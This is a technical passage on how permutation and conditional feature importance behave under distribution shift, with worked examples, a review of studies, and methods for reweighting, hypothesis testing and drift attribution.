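The earlier result that a zero PFI means a correct model doesn't use the feature holds only for the values that occur in the test population. For example, a feature that decides every prediction over a year can have no importance when the test data come from a single month.

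### Extrapolation before any shuffling

In a new population, the test rows may lie outside the region covered by the training data even before a feature is permuted. The model then extrapolates in the predictions used for the baseline loss as well as in those made after permutation.

Suppose that $Y=X+\varepsilon$ and that a random forest learned this relation almost perfectly from values of $X$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any $x$ above 1, each tree uses its last leaf, so the forest predicts about 1. PFI is about 0.17 on test data like the training data, but zero if the test values lie between 1 and 2, where a correct model would still score 0.17. PFI is also zero in the road-ice example, but the baseline loss differs between the two cases, staying the same for the road-ice model and growing by a third for the forest.

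Smooth models can err in the other direction. Let $X$ be standard normal in training, and let the fitted model be

$$f(x)=x+0.1(x^3-3x).$$

The nonlinear model's expected loss in the training population is only 0.06 above the minimum, and its PFI is 2, the same as the correct model's. If the standard deviation of $X$ doubles, the nonlinear model's PFI rises to 15.2, while the correct model's rises to 8. A shift in the mean also changes the nonlinear model's PFI because of its nonlinearity. If the mean of $X$ rises by 2, that model's PFI rises from 2 to 4.4, while the correct model's stays at 2.

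*Predicting into unknown space?* (2020) proposes a way to find such rows before any shuffling. The method standardizes the features, multiplies each by its importance in the model, and measures the distance from a new row to the nearest training row. The weights stop irrelevant features from dominating the distance, but they depend on the training population. If the road-ice model were trained only on summer days, temperature would have no importance and so a weight of zero. A freezing day would then look like familiar data, even though the training data included no ice.

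### Replacement values from training data or from test data

When the training and test populations differ, the scores depend on where the replacement values come from. An analyst can shuffle the test column or draw values from the training column, and can fit the conditional sampler on either data set. The table compares the scores of $X_1$ in the running example.

| Test population | PFI, test values | PFI, training values | CFI, test sampler | CFI, training sampler |
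|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mean of $X_1$ higher by 3 | 2 | 11 | 0.38 | 9.38 |
| Means of both features higher by 3 | 2 | 11 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Standard deviation of $X_1$ doubled | 8 | 5 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The 11 in the second row is the usual 2 plus the squared mean shift, $3^2=9$. With test values, PFI measures how much the model relies on differences between cases within the new population. With training values, it also includes the model's reliance on the difference between the old and new populations. The training sampler does well in the third row because the higher $X_2$ leads it to draw higher values of $X_1$, whose mean is only 0.3 away from the new mean.

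Test values are the better default for describing a model in its new population, but training values are useful when the feature barely varies in that population. In the road-ice example, if a tenth of the training days were freezing, drawing replacement temperatures from them would give a PFI of 0.1 in July. This would show that the model uses temperature, which shuffling the July column cannot reveal. For CFI, the test set may also be too small to fit a good sampler, so the analyst may have to choose between an outdated sampler fitted to the training data and a noisy one fitted to the test data. Under pure concept shift, using training or test values makes no difference apart from sampling error, because the features have the same distribution in both data sets.

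Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, compared drawing replacement values evenly from all earlier rows with drawing them mostly from recent ones. They used a stream of electricity-price data with about 45,000 rows and a forest that kept learning as rows arrived. The model had to adapt when they swapped the values of its most important feature with those of a randomly chosen one. After the swap, only the scores based mostly on recent rows matched ordinary PFI computed in separate time intervals. They explain that the older values lay outside the current data and skewed the scores. However, ordinary PFI in each interval also uses recent values, so scores based on recent rows were bound to match it more closely. The result shows that the source of the replacement values matters in practice, but not that recent values are right for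 every purpose.

### Evidence from hospitals and data streams

The most direct test of PFI in a new population comes from Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*. They trained models on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg, Germany, and tested them on 301 children in Düsseldorf. The two groups differed in most recorded variables. For example, 76% of the Düsseldorf children had appendicitis, compared with 57% in Regensburg, and the appendix was visible on ultrasound in 24%, compared with 65%.

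The random forest's AUROC for diagnosis fell from 0.96 in the original Regensburg study to 0.85 in Düsseldorf. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it. The researchers measured each feature's importance as the drop in AUROC after shuffling its values. The three most important features in Düsseldorf were the diameter of the appendix, its visibility, and peritonitis, the same three as in Regensburg.

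This is good evidence that the top of a ranking can stay the same after a large shift, but the scores may still have changed. They varied much more between bootstrap samples (repeated random resamples of the patients) in Düsseldorf, so substantial changes could have gone undetected. The researchers also rebuilt the models in another programming language for the second study, so the two studies didn't test the same fitted models. None of the Düsseldorf children with a recorded value had ileus (a blocked or inactive bowel) or enteritis, so these features could hardly have scored at all, because shuffling their columns changes nothing apart from the effect of filled-in missing values.

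Fumagalli and colleagues show that importance can also change abruptly. They generated a stream of 20,000 loan-style records and, halfway through, switched the classification rule from one based on salary and age to one based on education and age. Importance moved from salary to education soon afterward. Before the switch, commission also had a high score, because it depends directly on salary and the forest had learned to use it. But the forest kept learning throughout, so the new scores reflect a changed model as well as a changed population. If a frozen model ignored education, education's PFI would have been zero both before and after the switch.

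### Evidence from other importance measures

Many studies of changing importance use other measures, most commonly SHAP, and their results don't carry over directly to PFI or CFI. *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients* reports SHAP scores for 639 patients from outside the hospital that supplied the training data. How far patients could open their mouths before treatment remained the most important feature in both a random forest and a boosted-tree model. The choice of model changed the rank of an oral health questionnaire within this single population, from fourth in the forest to second in the boosted trees.

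SHAP scores computed from predictions don't use the outcome, so pure concept shift doesn't change them when the model is fixed. When the true coefficient of $X_1$ changes from 1 to −0.5 in the running example, PFI falls from 2 to −1 but every SHAP value stays the same. Under a covariate shift that doubles the standard deviation of $X_1$, the average absolute SHAP value of $X_1$ doubles if the reference values come from the test population, while its PFI quadruples.

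Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, uses attribution scores that need no outcomes. The thesis compares how a model's predictions are distributed among the features in training data and in new data, which can give a warning before any outcomes are available. Because the comparison doesn't use outcomes, an unchanged distribution is no evidence that the model is still correct.

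Studies over time can also mix changes in the model with changes in the population. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* computes SHAP scores separately for each month using five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation trains new models each month, so a change in a score could come from either source.

Other studies measure associations in the data instead of a model's reliance on its features. *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (2025) ranked features by mutual information with the outcome and found that the top ten differed clearly between the training and test sets of one public data set. *A New Natural Language Processing–Inspired Methodology (Detection, Initial Characterization, and Semantic Characterization)* found that circulatory diseases became more strongly correlated with death over time in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital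 records. This suggests that an old model's PFI might change too, but the size and direction of the change would depend on the model's coefficients and on the other features.

Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) report a larger change in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*. They used the abundance of RNA transcripts to predict how strongly the transcripts respond to a gene-silencing experiment. The rank correlation between abundance and response was −0.468 on day 2 and −0.001 on day 7 in the same cell line. A linear model trained on day 2 had an $R^2$ of 0.356 on held-out day-2 data but −0.145 on day 7. In a second cell line, the day-2 correlation was −0.282.

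If the ordinary covariance also vanished by day 7, a linear model with abundance as its only feature would have a PFI of zero on that day. But part of the original relationship may come from how the researchers defined the response. They subtracted the day-2 measurement from the day-7 measurement, so high abundance on day 2 tends to lower the response automatically. When they recomputed the response from separate transcripts, the linear model's $R^2$ still fell, but only from 0.051 on day 2 to 0.006 on day 7. They measured importance by coefficient size for linear models and by a split-based score for trees, so the study doesn't show how much PFI or CFI would have changed.

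## Estimating and tracking importance under shift

An analyst with enough labeled rows from the new population can compute PFI and CFI on them, but the outcomes are often missing. A hospital that adopts a model today has its patients' features but will not know for months who died within 90 days. The methods available depend on which data the analyst has and on whether the goal is to measure the model's reliance on a feature, find the cause of a rise in loss, or identify which features changed.

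### Reweighting old outcomes

Suppose the analyst has labeled rows from an old population, the source, but only features from the new one, the target. Under covariate shift, source rows can stand in for target rows if each counts in proportion to how common it is in the target relative to the source. The weight is the density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the densities of the features in the two populations. The weighted average of the source losses estimates the target's baseline loss.

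The loss after shuffling involves two rows. One supplies the outcome and the other features, and an independent row $X'$ supplies the replacement value. Both must look like target rows, so both need a weight:

$$\mathbb E_T\big[L(Y,f(X'_j,X_{-j}))\big]=\mathbb E_S\big[w(X)\,w_j(X'_j)\,L(Y,f(X'_j,X_{-j}))\big].$$

Here $w_j$ is the density ratio of feature $j$ alone. The row's own weight must still include the original value of feature $j$, even though the model no longer sees it, because the outcome depends on it. Over all pairs of source rows, the estimate is

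$$\widehat{\mathrm{PFI}}{}_j^{\,T}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}w(x_i)\,w_j(x_{kj})\,L\big(y_i,f(x_{kj},x_{i,-j})\big)}{\sum_{i\neq k}w(x_i)\,w_j(x_{kj})}-\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

Weighting only the rows gives the wrong score, because the replacement values still follow the source distribution. If the mean of $X_1$ in the running example rises by 1, the score is 3 instead of 2. An analyst who has the target features can avoid the second weight by drawing replacement values directly from the target column. For CFI, the analyst fits the conditional sampler on the target features and weights only the rows.

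In practice the analyst has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell target rows from source rows. By Bayes' rule, $w(x)$ is the classifier's odds that $x$ comes from the target, multiplied by the number of source rows and divided by the number of target rows.

### What the weights cost

Unequal weights waste data, since a few heavy rows dominate the average. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, $n/\mathbb E_S[w^2]$. Suppose a single feature is standard normal in the source and its mean is higher by $\delta$ in the target. Then

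$$w(x)=e^{\delta x-\delta^2/2},\qquad \mathbb E_S[w^2]=e^{\delta^2}.$$

A shift of one unit reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 source rows to about 368, and a shift of two units reduces it to about 18. These figures exactly describe the precision of an average when the loss is unrelated to the weights, as the baseline loss is when the model is correct and the noise is constant.

Correlation between features can make a modest shift reduce the effective sample size far more. In the running example, 1,000 rows have an effective sample size of about 349 if the means of both features rise by one unit, but about 5 if only the mean of $X_1$ rises. The second number is so low because many target rows then have $X_1$ exceeding $X_2$ by an amount that is rare in the source.

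A target distribution wider than the source is even worse. For a normal feature, the average squared weight is infinite once the target variance is at least twice the source variance, so doubling the standard deviation is more than enough. The effective sample size computed from the observed weights may still look healthy, because the sample probably doesn't include the rows that would have enormous weights.

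Weighting requires the source data to overlap with the target data. If the source data for the road-ice model come from July and the target is January, the source has no rows below freezing to weight.

Concept shift is more dangerous because it can't be detected from the features without outcomes from the target data. In the earlier example where the true coefficient of $X_1$ changes from 1 to −0.5, every weight is 1, so the reweighted PFI stays at 2 instead of falling to −1.

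### A hypothesis test for the target

*Covariate Shift Corrected Conditional Randomization Test* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same weights to test whether, in the target population, a feature $X$ carries information about the outcome beyond that in a set of other variables $Z$. It also allows for surrogates $V$, which are variables that arise between the feature and the outcome. In the paper's example, family income is the feature, SAT score is the surrogate and college admission is the outcome. If wealthy parents in the source population pay for test preparation, income predicts admission there. Income might not predict admission in a population where few people buy test preparation, even if colleges treat equal applicants equally in both populations. The weights must therefore cover $X$, $Z$ and $V$, although the test conditions only on $Z$.

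1. For each source row, draw many replacement values of $X$ from its distribution given $Z$ in the target.
2. Score the original value and the replacements with a chosen function of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, and record the rank of the original among them.
3. Divide the possible ranks into $L$ equal groups, and add up the weights of the rows that fall into each group.
4. Compare each total with $n/L$, its expected value if $X$ adds nothing. Reject that hypothesis if the totals are too uneven.

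The scoring function can be the loss of a fitted model, which would make the method similar to the Watson–Wright test. Unlike that one-sided test, it would also detect original values that do consistently worse than their replacements. Xu and colleagues use the product of $X$ and $Y$.

They prove that the false positive rate approaches the chosen level as the source sample grows. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the features in both populations and that the average fourth power of the weights is finite. For a normal feature, the second assumption holds only if the target variance is less than four-thirds of the source variance. In their simulations with estimated weights, the false positive rate was slightly too high when few rows were available for estimating the weights.

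Large weights also reduce the test's power. To counter this, Xu and colleagues subtract a control variate, a function of the features that has a known target mean and helps predict a row's group. One simulation had 500 labeled source rows and an effect that ran through the surrogate only in the target. The corrected test detected the effect in 44% of trials, and an earlier resampling method detected it in 33%. Adding the control variate raised the corrected test's rate to 80%. This advantage disappeared when the model for the surrogate was badly wrong.

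Xu and colleagues then tested whether COVID-19 medication was related to death within 90 days, with 1,131 patients admitted before November 30, 2021 as the source and 792 later patients as the target. The two versions of the corrected test gave p-values of 0.025 and 0.032, while the resampling method gave 0.663. They interpret the smaller p-values as a gain in power. But mortality fell from 14.3% to 3.7% between the two periods, and they suggest vaccines, better treatment and new variants as possible reasons, none of which is among the covariates. If these factors changed the risk of death for patients with the same covariate values, that is concept shift, and the test's guarantee does not apply.

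### Predicting the loss instead of measuring it

An earlier method, PRoFILE, needs neither weights nor target outcomes. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) introduce it in *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*. PRoFILE trains a second network alongside the prediction model, which uses the model's inner layers to predict the model's loss on each row. A feature's score for a row is the rise in predicted loss when the analyst masks that feature, for instance with a zero.

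They offer two ways to train the loss predictor. The first trains it only to rank pairs of rows by loss. This discards the scale of the loss, so the resulting scores can rank features but cannot replace a PFI measured in units of loss. The second trains it to make predictions that fall within a range obtained by running the model repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random.

The scores cannot be immune to concept shift, although the paper concludes that they are "immune to a wide variety of distribution shifts". The loss predictor takes only features as input, so it returns the same scores whether the true coefficient of $X_1$ is 1 or −0.5.

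The loss predictor causes a problem even without shift. It does not have access to the row's original outcome, so it estimates the loss for a typical case with the masked values. In the running example, the correct model has an expected loss of $\sigma^2$ at every point. A perfect loss predictor would return $\sigma^2$ before and after masking and give both features a score of zero, although their PFI is 2. Any nonzero score in this example would come from errors in the loss predictor.

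Thiagarajan and colleagues tested PRoFILE on corrupted photographs and on simulated data in which they changed the correlations by up to 0.2 or raised the variances by 0.25 to 0.75. They masked the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much the model's predicted probability changed. PRoFILE did better than LIME, SHAP and another masking method in nearly all these tests. Because this measure doesn't use the outcome, the results show that PRoFILE finds inputs to which the prediction is sensitive, but not that it estimates how much the loss would grow. Predicted loss also rose steadily with the severity of the image corruption, so it is useful for detecting such shifts.

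### Following the score in a labeled stream

Some applications deliver outcomes continuously, as when an electricity price moves up or down soon after the forecast. Incremental permutation feature importance (iPFI), the method of Fumagalli and colleagues whose drift experiments appeared earlier, updates the score with every row:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PFI}}_{j,t}=(1-\alpha)\,\widehat{\mathrm{PFI}}_{j,t-1}+\alpha\Big[L\big(y_t,f_t(\tilde x_j,x_{t,-j})\big)-L\big(y_t,f_t(x_t)\big)\Big].$$

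The bracketed term is the increase in loss on the newest row when a value from an earlier row replaces its value of feature $j$. The model $f_t$ learns from row $t$ only after this loss is computed, so each row serves as test data first. The analyst stores only the current scores and a small reservoir of past rows.

The reservoir determines which past values can replace the current one. Uniform sampling makes every earlier row equally likely to supply the replacement. With geometric sampling, each new row overwrites a random one of the $m$ stored rows, so the chance of drawing an old row is multiplied by $1-1/m$ at each step.

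For a fixed model and a stable population, a score that starts at zero is, on average, too low by a fraction $(1-\alpha)^k$ of the true PFI after $k$ updates. With $\alpha=0.001$, it is still 37% too low after 1,000 rows. Dividing by $1-(1-\alpha)^k$ removes this bias. The remaining variance shrinks with $\alpha$, and under uniform sampling its upper bound is roughly proportional to $-\alpha\log\alpha$. Geometric sampling adds a term proportional to $1/m$ because a short reservoir reuses the same few values. If the model changes, this adds a bias bounded by how much the earlier models' predictions differ from the current model's on real and shuffled rows.

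Fumagalli and colleagues found values of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable. The table shows the effect of $\alpha$ in the running example with $\sigma^2=0.1$, when replacement values are drawn uniformly from a long, stable history.

| $\alpha$ | Comparable window | Rows until half of a sudden change shows | Standard deviation around a PFI of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199 rows | 69 | 0.21 |
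| 0.001 | 1,999 rows | 693 | 0.07 |

Cutting the noise to a third makes the score respond ten times more slowly. Averaging over ten replacement values per row, as Fumagalli and colleagues do, lowers the standard deviations to 0.12 and 0.04 without slowing the response, but it requires more model evaluations.

They also checked iPFI against ordinary PFI on fixed models, where ordinary PFI is available. They rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and summed the differences across all features. The median total was about 0.01 on simulated loan records and 0.13 on census and bank marketing data. The two kinds of sampling did equally well, as the choice between them matters only when the features drift. In another test on the loan stream, they swapped two important columns with two unimportant ones halfway through. The incremental scores reflected the change at once, while PFI computed at fixed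 intervals did not reflect it until the next interval.

Computing a second set of scores for a frozen copy of the model would separate changes in the model from changes in the population, since only changes in the population can affect the frozen copy's scores.

### Which change raised the loss

When the baseline loss has grown, an analyst with labeled rows from both populations can estimate how much each change in the distribution contributed. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2023) uses a causal graph to split the joint distribution into the conditional distributions of each variable given its direct causes. It estimates the loss if only some of these conditional distributions switched to their target versions, by weighting source rows with the density ratios of the ones that switched. The contribution of each conditional distribution is its Shapley value, the extra loss from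 switching it, averaged over all possible switching orders.

In a one-feature example, the source has $Y=X+\varepsilon$ with $X$ standard normal, and the model is $f=x$. In the target, the mean of $X$ is 1 and its coefficient is 0.5. Changing only the mean leaves the expected squared error unchanged because the model is still correct. Changing only the coefficient raises the error by 0.25, and changing both raises it by 0.5. The mean shift therefore adds 0 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.125. The coefficient receives the other 0.375.

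PFI answers a different question about the same data. It falls from 2 to 1, entirely because of the coefficient.

The result depends on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a linear model's loss rises by the same amount whether $X$ causes $Y$ and the mean of $X$ shifts, or $Y$ causes $X$ and the mean of $Y$ shifts. The whole increase should be attributed to the distribution of $X$ in the first case and to that of $Y$ in the second, but the two cases can't be distinguished from the loss alone. The method also still requires overlap, and its weights are still noisy.

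They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and applied in the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) to age. Adding older patients back improved performance in the South by 10.8%. With only 250 target rows, the method thus found the cause they had introduced, but nobody knows the correct shares for the rest of the increase.

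In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain changes in performance at the level of single features without a full causal graph. They first divide the change into three parts, due to shifts in a few baseline variables such as age and sex, in the other features given those variables, and in the outcome given all of them. For the second and third parts, they then score each feature by how well a shift in it would explain why performance changed more in some groups of cases than in others. These scores are shares of explained variation, so they don't add up to the lost accuracy.

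Their estimates combine the density ratio with a model that predicts the loss from the features. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the ratio and the loss model, much as in the double robustness of CFI. In simulations, their 90% confidence intervals came close to 90% coverage as the sample size grew, while intervals from simpler estimates did not.

In one application, a model for hospital readmission had an accuracy of 70% on general patients and 53% on patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the distribution of the features. The means of nearly all the features differed between the groups, so comparing means could not show which ones mattered most. The decomposition singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. This made sense to the clinicians, because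 more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. By contrast, when a model of public health insurance was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, its accuracy fell from 84% to 66% mainly because the outcome depended differently on the features, above all on income.

Without the graph, Feng and colleagues have to assume what a shift in one feature would look like, and in particular that the features under study come causally before the rest. Their method also gives no breakdown for the baseline variables. Lyu and colleagues, whose COVID-19 example appeared earlier, address the narrower task of attributing concept shift to individual features.

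### Which feature moved

The analyst can also study changes in the data alone by training a classifier to separate old rows from new ones and computing its PFI. This is the same classifier whose odds provided the density-ratio weights. If it does better than chance on held-out rows, its PFI shows which features it uses to tell old rows from new ones; otherwise, it has found no change. This method doesn't require outcomes, though the analyst may include the outcome as another column.

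A feature can score high even if its own distribution has not moved. Suppose only the mean of $X_1$ rises by 1 in the running example. The best classifier gives $X_1$ a weight of 5.26 and $X_2$ a weight of −4.74, because a high $X_1$ suggests a new row mainly when $X_2$ is low. With equally many old and new rows, its accuracy is 0.87. Shuffling $X_1$ lowers that to 0.50, and shuffling $X_2$ lowers it to 0.64, although the distribution of $X_2$ has not changed. $X_2$ is a suppressor here, like the noise feature of Wilming and colleagues. Comparing each column's old and new distributions would show that only $X_1$ moved.

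Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, tested how well such scores find altered features. They took 1,000 rows at a time from seven benchmark data sets, removed any existing drift by reordering the rows, and standardized the columns. Starting at a random point in the middle third, they altered one to five randomly chosen features. They then trained models to predict when a row was observed, which extends the classifier to more than two periods. The table shows how well a neural network's PFI ranked altered features above unaltered ones, measured by the AUC (AUROC) averaged over 200 runs, where 0.5 is chance.

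| Change to the feature | AUC, one feature altered | AUC, five features altered |
|---|---|---|
| Set to a constant (zero) | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Fixed shift of 1 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Values permuted across rows | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Larger shifts were easier to find. Permuted values were the hardest to find, and Hinder and colleagues don't say why, but permutation keeps the column's distribution and changes only its relation to the other columns. A constant or a shift changes the column's mean or its set of values, and noise changes its spread. A model must therefore learn an interaction to detect permutation. In the running example, permuting $X_1$ removes its correlation with $X_2$, and a logistic regression on the two features would learn slopes of zero. If a column is independent of all the others, no method can detect that it was permuted.

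Even a model that learns the interaction may not identify which feature was permuted. With only two features, permuting $X_1$ and permuting $X_2$ produce the same distribution, so both features receive the same score. In this experiment, the permuted column is labeled as altered and its partners as unaltered, so a high score for a partner lowers the AUC. In a second experiment, with simulated networks of variables, Hinder and colleagues count a feature as drifting even when only its correlation with another has changed. By that rule, some of the errors in the last row of the table would be correct.

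The results also depend on the model. A random forest's PFI reached 0.84 for a single permuted feature, and incremental scores for the neural network reached 0.80, so the 0.59 partly reflects what that network failed to learn. PFI from a lasso, a penalized linear model, stayed near 0.5 for every kind of change.

Hinder and colleagues also combined the time-predicting model with iPFI to look for faulty sensors in a simulated water network, where readings also vary with daily and weekly demand. The scores of the two faulty sensors rose after each fault, with some delay.

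In practice, a faulty join has the same effect as permuting values. Each column still looks normal on its own, but if outcomes are available, the rise in baseline loss makes the error easier to catch.
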